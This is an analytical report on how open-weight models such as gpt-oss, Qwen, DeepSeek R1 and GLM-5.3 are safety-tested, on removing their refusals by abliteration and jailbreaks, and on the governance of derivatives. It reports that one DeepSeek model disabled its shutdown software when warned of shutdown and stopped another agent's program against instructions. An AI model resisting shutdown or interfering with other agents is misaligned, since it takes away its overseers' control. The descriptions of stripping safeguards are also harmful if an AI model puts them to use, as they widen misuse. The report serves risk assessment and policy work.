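Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger of its two models. They assumed the attacker was a team with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Besides training one version to stop refusing, they trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

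For comparison, the researchers used o3, a strong closed model from OpenAI, and the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its high-risk threshold, so a result below o3's would suggest that the release was tolerable. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals.

The biology-trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three internal tests. It had little or no lead over the Chinese models on three of the four. It matched Kimi K2 on laboratory knowledge, scored slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and was within the margin of error of all three Chinese models on the written threat questions. It clearly beat them at troubleshooting experiments, but so did gpt-oss before the extra training.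 SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests, on which the trained versions scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The released gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The gain from extra training on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble with tools. The researchers compared these results only with o3's, so the study did not measure the cyber abilities of the Chinese models.

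OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the researchers gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, which should have biased the comparison the other way by exaggerating gpt-oss's lead over its rivals.

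The Chinese models took the tests without harmful fine-tuning or the same tools, which is a serious limitation for anyone assessing Qwen or DeepSeek. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the models' worst case. When the models refused the written threat questions, the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers. They also tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a search product apparently based on R1, as a rough guide to what web access adds. Neither step shows what R1 or Qwen3 Thinking could do if a determined attacker retrained it.

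The study also warns against judging each release only by what it adds. Successive open-weight models could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

### How far the comparison has aged

Newer Chinese models are more capable than the ones in OpenAI's comparison. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it similar in overall ability to GPT-5, which OpenAI released after o3. The best open-weight models are therefore no longer below o3, at least in the five fields CAISI tested, which include cybersecurity but not biological misuse.

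The most recent biology comparison is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company tested its open-weight model, Beam, and 12 others, including gpt-oss-120B and models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. The scores can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because Reflection AI used newer versions of some of SecureBio's tests.

Qwen3.8 Max, Alibaba's largest model in the comparison, scored 59% on general molecular biology, 43.4% on advanced research problems and 60% on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens (the reference scores for human specialists were 33%, 14% and 31%, respectively). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% on practical virology, compared with 21.1% for experts. The tests use written questions, so a high score does not show that a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

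Chemical knowledge seems to have grown too. On the chemistry part of WMDP, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, compared with 64% for Qwen2.5-72B in the Safety Gap Toolkit study. Both studies took the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability, so the scores are reasonably comparable. If someone removed GLM-5.3's refusals as completely as Dombrowski and colleagues removed Qwen2.5's, the product of its score and its compliance rate would be proportionally higher.

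Reflection AI also sent the models 398 high-risk biology requests that they should refuse. Muse Glimmer, from Meta, refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120B 61.3%. The other ten models, including all the Chinese ones, each refused at most 35.9%. Because the original releases of these ten already answer most of the requests, removing their refusals could multiply their effective capability by at most about 1.6 (1 ÷ 0.641) under the toolkit's formula. The equivalent limit for gpt-oss-120B is 2.6.

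In one small trial, twenty participants without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group's average was higher, 6.6 against 0.4, mostly because one participant scored 56.

Reflection AI's trial is too small to support its firm conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. Two of ten Kimi users scored above zero, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Reflection AI also does not report removing either model's refusals, so this was not a worst-case test. The company judges Beam by what it adds to existing open-weight models, so it has an interest in showing that its rivals are already capable.

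### Government tests of Chinese models

Government testers have concentrated on cybersecurity, where refusals obscure less of a model's capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind comparable closed models, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program operates from its compiled form), but the testers got past these refusals by retrying.

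In one of AISI's simulations, a model has to carry out a 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated network had no active defenders. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so it expects the results to slightly understate their maximum ability.

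CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, made by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit without an openly malicious purpose. Removing its refusals would therefore raise its score little on such tasks, and the original release's score is already close to what a misuser would get without further training. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 behaved similarly in a joint test by the two institutes, helping with exploits and offensive operations without objecting.

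In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models in the test and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI measured how detailed the answers were but did not check their accuracy, so the result shows willingness to answer rather than capability. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because people can abliterate an open-weight model to remove its refusals.

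For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the external filters around the American closed models to measure their full ability. It states that it did not test any version of a model with the safeguards from its training removed.

### Which releases have a worst-case test

Most tests with refusals removed cover Qwen models that a laboratory can run cheaply. The table lists the main published evidence on dangerous capability for each release.

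| Release | What testers measured | Refusals removed first? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B | Hazardous knowledge and compliance (Dombrowski and colleagues) | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B, three Qwen3.5 models, Qwen3.8-27B | Errors in hazardous chemical and biological answers (Russinovich) | Yes |
| Qwen3 Thinking | Biology (Wallace and colleagues) | No |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Biology and chemistry (Reflection AI) | No |
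| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Biology (Wallace and colleagues) | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber (CAISI, AISI), biology and chemistry (Reflection AI) | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber (CAISI, AISI), biology and chemistry (Reflection AI) | No |

No worst-case test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8 Max or GLM-5.2 appears to have been published, so the existing scores are lower bounds on their capabilities. In cybersecurity, removing refusals alone would probably raise the scores only slightly, because the models seldom refuse the tasks. In biology, refusals lowered scores little on SecureBio's advanced research problems, where only one of the 13 models refused more often than Beam, at 4.9%. Refusals could hide more capability on questions about actual weapons, which public tests mostly avoid.

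Even the tests marked "yes" are less thorough than OpenAI's. Russinovich tested the unprotected Qwen models only as a baseline for his defence. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to become better at causing harm, but neither Russinovich nor Dombrowski and colleagues did this with a Qwen model, so the Qwen results may understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

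## What these results mean for judging the original release

Judging an open-weight release means asking both how the published weights behave and how modified versions behave. Safe behavior in the published weights is weak evidence that modified versions will be safe. DeepSeek's tests of R1 complicate this further because the model on DeepSeek's website has a filter that the downloadable weights lack.

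### R1 with and without DeepSeek's filter

DeepSeek's filter, which it calls a risk control system, compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a list of safety standards, and V3 judges whether the service should retract the answer. This all runs on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download R1 or build on it don't get the filter.

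The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, reports results with and without the filter on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or refused, and its labels matched human labels on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek then combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. The table shows the results as percentages.

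| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, plain questions | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |
| V3, weights alone | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 25.4 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8 | 29.7 | 5.4 | 25.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
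| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |

Without the website's filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to about 282 of the plain questions (25.2%), compared with about 95 (8.5%) with it. Under jailbreaks, the unsafe rate was 85.9% without the filter and 4.3% with it, mainly because the filter blocked the conversation. Anyone who fine-tunes or quantizes R1 starts from the unfiltered model, so the higher rates are the right baseline for a derivative. The lower rates apply only to the website, not to derivatives or the original download.

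Some of DeepSeek's claims hold only for the filtered service. The paper describes R1 as exceptionally good at handling questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. With the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of them, the second-lowest rate in the comparison, after filtered V3's. The weights alone gave unsafe answers to 28.9%, the highest rate.

The paper's average over six public safety tests also hides most of the filter's effect. The average falls from 95.0 with the filter to 85.9 without it, but only HarmBench has a separate score for the weights alone, so the other five scores are the same in both averages. On HarmBench, R1's safety score falls from 89.3 to 35.0 without the filter. DeepSeek attributes the weak result to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, a different kind of harm from help with a weapon. When the graders saw only R1's final answers and not its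 written reasoning, the unfiltered score was 58.0. People who run R1 at home can read the reasoning, so the 35.0 score applies to them.

DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages. R1 scored 85.9% with the filter and 74.2% without it. DeepSeek considers the lower score a moderate level of safety for the open version. A safe answer earns five points and a refusal earns four, so a filter that blocks many conversations raises the score even if users learn nothing.

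The filter may work less well outside DeepSeek's own templates. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, used simple English jailbreaks to get accurate instructions for drugs and weapons from DeepSeek's website. The testers assumed that the filter was active. They counted successes but gave no success rate, so their result shows that the filter has gaps but not how large they are.

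DeepSeek advises companies to build a similar filter if they offer R1 to their own customers, and it publishes the instructions it gives V3. A company could put the same filter around a derivative. Few home users could run it, because V3 is as large as R1, and someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to.

The table is less useful for comparing developers. DeepSeek tested its rivals' models together with any filters their makers use, so R1's weights alone are at a disadvantage against Claude or GPT-4o. DeepSeek concludes that open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because downloaded copies have no filter. R1's results fit this explanation, but Qwen2.5-72B, also open-weight, did about as well as Claude and GPT-4o.

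### Judging a release as if its refusals were absent

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI object to estimating the harm of an open release by counting the model's refusals. They accept that this is useful but point out that the counts describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. They therefore ran the worst-case test of gpt-oss. A New York University professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) goes further and considers the safeguards on open-weight models effectively meaningless.

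*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism that found almost no guardrails on abliterated open models. The article questions whether developers should release a model at all if it has dangerous latent abilities and no robust guardrails.

The best recent case for this position comes from Anthropic, a competitor of the Chinese laboratories. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of Zhipu AI's newest large model. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

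According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, the original GLM-5.3 refused about as often as Anthropic's models. After Anthropic abliterated it, the refusal rate was 6%, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the altered version kept most of its normal abilities. A refusal test of the original would have rated GLM-5.3 about level with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open models are unsafe, but the drop after abliteration is consistent with what independent researchers found in Qwen models.

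However, the assumption has limits, because refusals are easy to remove only for someone who can run the model. Tom's Hardware notes that running a stripped GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power, and the same is true of R1. Realistically, only well-funded groups and customers of a hosting company that offers a stripped copy could misuse a model of that size. Anyone with a gaming computer could misuse a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, though that model can do less harm.

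In cybersecurity, the assumption matters for openly malicious requests, most of which GLM-5.2 refused in CAISI's test, but it changes little for exploit-development tasks, which GLM-5.2 never refused. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the official GLM-5.3 weights unaltered and that the model refused none of the tasks.

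A worst-case capability test can also miss harms that need little capability. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026, quotes Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre. He worries about models stripped of their safeguards that cheerfully encourage an isolated person to build a bomb. A small model that knows little chemistry would pass a weapons test but could still encourage someone in this way.

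If assessors treat every open model as though it had no refusals, they could also weaken developers' incentive to train models carefully, because developers that do would get the same mark as those that don't. Assessors can avoid this by publishing results for both the original and modified versions, since refusals still matter to people who run the original.

### Judging only what a release adds

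A second approach compares a new model with what people can already download. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier, closed releases because the company cannot intervene once the weights are public. Reflection AI judged its Beam model the same way. By this standard, another 8-billion-parameter Qwen with its safeguards removed adds almost nothing, because people can already choose among thousands of similar files.

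The result depends on the baseline, which changed quickly in 2026. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, reached step 11 on average in the 32-step simulated network attack described earlier. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

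The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Anthropic reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the same benchmark, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from general release. The two teams may have set up the test differently, so the increase from Kimi K3 is only approximate.

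GLM-5.3 looks like a small addition if the baseline includes Mythos, and a large one if it includes only models that anyone can download. The second baseline is better for judging misuse, since few attackers had access to Mythos. Even then, comparing each model only with the previous one can make a rapid rise look like a series of small steps, as OpenAI's researchers warned. A fixed reference, such as the best open model from a year earlier, would show the total rise.

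The comparison also has to treat the old and new models alike, which OpenAI's did not. To estimate fairly what a new Qwen or DeepSeek model adds, testers would have to remove the safeguards from both it and the strongest existing model, then retrain both. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Testing the weights that most people run

The case for continuing to test refusals is that most people use the original weights. Hub statistics offer rough support for this, since weakened versions were a tiny share of repositories in Sokhansanj's census. Hosted use also favours the originals. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release in October 2026, processing about 33.6 trillion tokens.

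Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested that model through DeepSeek's public service. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when it was also explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In a separate test, it stopped another agent's program to free memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun cautions that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

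These faults can harm customers who have no bad intentions, and a test of what criminals could do with a stripped copy would not find them. Over-refusal and poor answers to people in distress also affect ordinary users of the original, and refusal training can reduce or increase such problems.

Popularity is a weaker argument when the concern is deliberate misuse, because the few people who want help with a weapon are the most likely to look for a copy with its safeguards removed, whatever model most people use. Results for the original also don't carry over to ordinary derivatives. Han and Takahashi's function-calling and code models were derived from the same Qwen model, but their safety changed in opposite directions.

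Refusal tests also show how much effort misuse takes. Someone acting on impulse may give up when a model declines, but someone who plans for weeks will download another version. No study in this field has measured how many people fall into each group, so the protective value of refusals in open models is hard to estimate.

### Holding the modifier responsible

Some people put the responsibility on whoever changes or misuses the model. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed an automated tool for removing refusals, told NPR that AI models are tools and that criminal use follows from that. He also objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. Jane Horvath, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn, makes a related argument about bans on Chinese models, comparing the models to raw materials in Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

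Holding modifiers responsible for the safety of their versions works reasonably well when the modifier is an identifiable company with customers. After researchers reported that censorship had returned in Perplexity's version of R1, for example, the company fixed it. A hospital that fine-tunes Qwen3 on its own notes is better placed than Alibaba to test the result. But a modifier can't be responsible for damage it has no way of detecting, so this arrangement depends on the original developers publishing enough information for others to repeat their safety tests.

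The argument that a model is a tool, and that whoever modifies it is responsible for the result, works badly for anonymous uploaders and people who remove a model's safeguards at home, because they have to be found before anyone can hold them responsible. The original developer is easy to find, and it cannot reverse its decision to release the weights. The tool argument also leaves open how much a toolmaker should anticipate. Alibaba and DeepSeek know that people will remove their models' safeguards within days or weeks, so it is reasonable to ask them to test how the models behave afterwards.

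Licences give developers little legal control over people who modify their models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Qwen models made up 19.2% of them, nearly all under the Apache 2.0 licence and a few under the similar MIT licence. These licences allow use, modification and sharing for any purpose. Alibaba also has a usage policy that restricts certain uses, but neither the licences nor the model cards mention it.

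Chae and colleagues argue that courts would probably not enforce such a policy against someone who had never agreed to it, and that the broad rights in the licence would often override it. They report that DeepSeek attaches use restrictions to its own models, while its distilled models carry the MIT licence and the terms of the models they were built from. The full R1 is an exception because DeepSeek also released it under the MIT licence. Removing R1's safeguards therefore does not breach its licence, although using the modified model to commit a crime is still illegal.

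### The objection that closed models fail too

Defenders of open models point out that people also jailbreak closed ones. DeepSeek's table supports them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 26.2% of jailbroken questions, and GPT-4o to 30.4%. NPR reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence, and CBS News refers to the September 2026 disclosure that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. A closed model may also be more capable. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

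A model with a 26.2% failure rate offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 95% of the time (1 − 0.738¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because some questions are harder to get answered than others, but persistence clearly helps.

The better answer to the objection is that closed services can act against users who keep trying to jailbreak them. When the China Media Project tried one of its jailbreak prompts on ChatGPT, OpenAI terminated the testers' accounts. A closed developer can also fix a weakness for all users at once. As CTC Sentinel points out, nobody can recall an open-weight file. One successful edit to open weights works for every later question and for everyone who copies the edited file.

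The advantage of a closed model therefore depends on whether its developer monitors use and responds to misuse. A company that hosts an open model could do much the same with its own customers, and a careless closed service might offer little more protection than a downloadable model. The argument that closed models also fail is stronger for rare, determined attackers, who could buy access under many names, than for casual misusers, whom a ban or a few failed attempts may stop.

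### Chinese models and other open models

The method of removing refusals is not specific to Chinese models. Llama was the most common parent in the census of weakened models, and researchers have also removed nearly all refusals from Google's Gemma-4-31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The ability to remove refusals from Qwen or DeepSeek models is therefore an issue with open weights in general.

Government comparisons can mix the effect of the developer's country with the difference between open and closed models. In the comparison that found GLM-5.2 more permissive on biology than American models, CAISI ran the three Chinese models it named (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6) on its own servers without external filters. The American models were closed, and CAISI left their filters on for the safeguard tests. The comparison fairly reflects what users of each would encounter, but separating the two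 effects would require also testing an open American model such as gpt-oss, Gemma or Llama.

In Reflection AI's comparison, the original versions of two American open models, Muse Glimmer and gpt-oss-120B, refused far more high-risk biology requests than any Chinese model. Chinese developers can reasonably be criticised for that gap, which affects everyone who uses the original weights. The gap is much less informative about modified versions, because stripping the safeguards from all of these models removes most of the difference.

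Removing a model's safeguards leaves mainly what it knows and can do, which depends partly on its size and training data. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of some biological material. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model without the reduction. Early research described by NPR is more encouraging about removing information on biological weapons from training data, but no published comparison shows that such filtering gives a Western open model a lasting advantage over a Qwen model.

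Political restrictions do not reliably survive either. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to see whether it would inherit censorship. Semafor reports that DeepSeek's model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model described that evidence. This agrees with the finding that some behaviours transfer poorly through written outputs. CTGT sells customised models, though it told Semafor that the ones it ships do not use Chinese models. Restrictions can also return, as censorship did in one version of R1 after quantization, particularly when someone modifies a model's weights instead of training another model on its outputs.

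Chinese developers have also begun to limit what they release. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before release. Zhipu AI had delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company also warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

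These measures differ in how well they survive modification. Anthropic's results suggest that the strengthened refusals in GLM-5.3 did not last. Warning organisations helps them however the weights are later modified. Reducing an ability before release should outlast abliteration, because removing refusals cannot give the model a skill it lacks. But a well-funded attacker could try to train the skill back in, and defenders who use the model lose it too.

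Ding and Anderson also cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This is stronger evidence of misuse than download figures, but it does not show whether the attackers needed a modified version.

### What government testers, laws and hubs do

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have not published tests of modified weights in their main assessments of Chinese models. CAISI therefore calls its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound. For those tests, it tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a reader who overlooked the report's warning about abliteration could find the results reassuring.

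The joint test of Kimi K3 also left the model's trained-in safeguards in place. The institutes published the results in July, shortly before the weights were due to become public, and could run only selected tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. Testing before release gives a developer time to act on the findings, but testers can't examine a version with those safeguards removed unless the developer shares the weights. Anthropic, a private competitor, has therefore published more about a stripped GLM model than either government institute did in these reports.

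The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If they cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations. Their duties as a provider cover only the changes they made.

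Almost no derivative comes close to either threshold. Nous Research trained Qwen3.8-27B on two passes over about 52.8 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, that took about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/2,000 of even the lower threshold. Abliteration, an edit that removes a model's refusals, uses even less. Because the thresholds are based on computation, they suit a company that rebuilds a model but miss abliteration.

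The original developer may also be exempt from some duties. Chae and colleagues explain that the Act generally exempts developers of models under free and open-source licences from providing technical documentation to companies that build on them. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. A small Qwen model and its thousands of derivatives can therefore fall below all these thresholds.

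China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, nonbinding guidance published in September 2025, lists among its risks the spread of flaws from a foundation model to the models built on it. Uncensored versions are a different case, because the modifier introduced the flaw. A stricter measure may follow. Ding and Anderson report that China's Ministry of Commerce has drafted an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and that the draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. If the ministry treats publishing weights as an export, the rule would apply before anyone could modify the model.

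Model hubs have the most direct control over public derivatives because they can remove files or limit access. According to the International AI Safety Report, which NPR cites, platforms such as Hugging Face can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes. An abliterated general-purpose model doesn't clearly fit that description, and Hugging Face lists thousands of them. Weidmann is already preparing to keep his tool available if hubs remove such models. Removal would still make the models harder for casual users to find, but it would also hinder researchers and security staff who have legitimate uses for them.

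### Recording inherited safety on model cards

Chae and colleagues propose that model cards record where a model's safety behaviour came from. Their template covers the parent models, any synthetic training data, the teacher model used in any distillation, any AI feedback used in training, and safety tests under realistic misuse. They call the current lack of this information a hidden heritage problem, because someone choosing a derivative cannot tell which model its refusals came from.

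Current model cards fall far short of this. Of the 500 models in the January 2026 survey, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had one with safety-related keywords, though that count includes cards that mention a risk without testing for it. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Qwen's cards tended to contain few of the keywords, while Meta's and Google's contained more. Derivatives are worse documented. Only 26 of the 562 Qwen3-1.7B derivatives that Han and Takahashi audited passed their documentation check.

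Better records of what each model was built from would prevent some of the errors described earlier. Researchers who tested a 70-billion-parameter "R1" would have seen that it was based on Llama. A hospital could see that a model was derived from a version with its safeguards removed. Chae and colleagues also suggest signed, machine-readable records that follow a model from one upload to the next, because people who copy weights often don't copy the documentation.

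Their template treats safety scores as optional and secondary to provenance, but the evidence on Qwen derivatives points against that choice. Knowing that a model came from Qwen3-1.7B would not have shown whether it refused more or fewer harmful requests than its parent. Similarly, a record that correctly listed R1 1776 as the parent of its 8-bit copy would not have shown that censorship had returned in the copy. A useful card would therefore need results from a new test of the exact file, alongside the parent's results, clearly labelled.

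Chae and colleagues acknowledge that makers may report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by the hubs. An uploader can hide a model's parent by leaving that field blank or entering the wrong model. Hugging Face could check some of these claims by comparing the uploaded weights with those of the stated parent, which would also show which files are copies. Running a short standard safety test on the most-downloaded derivatives would cost more, but testing a few hundred files would cover a large share of use.
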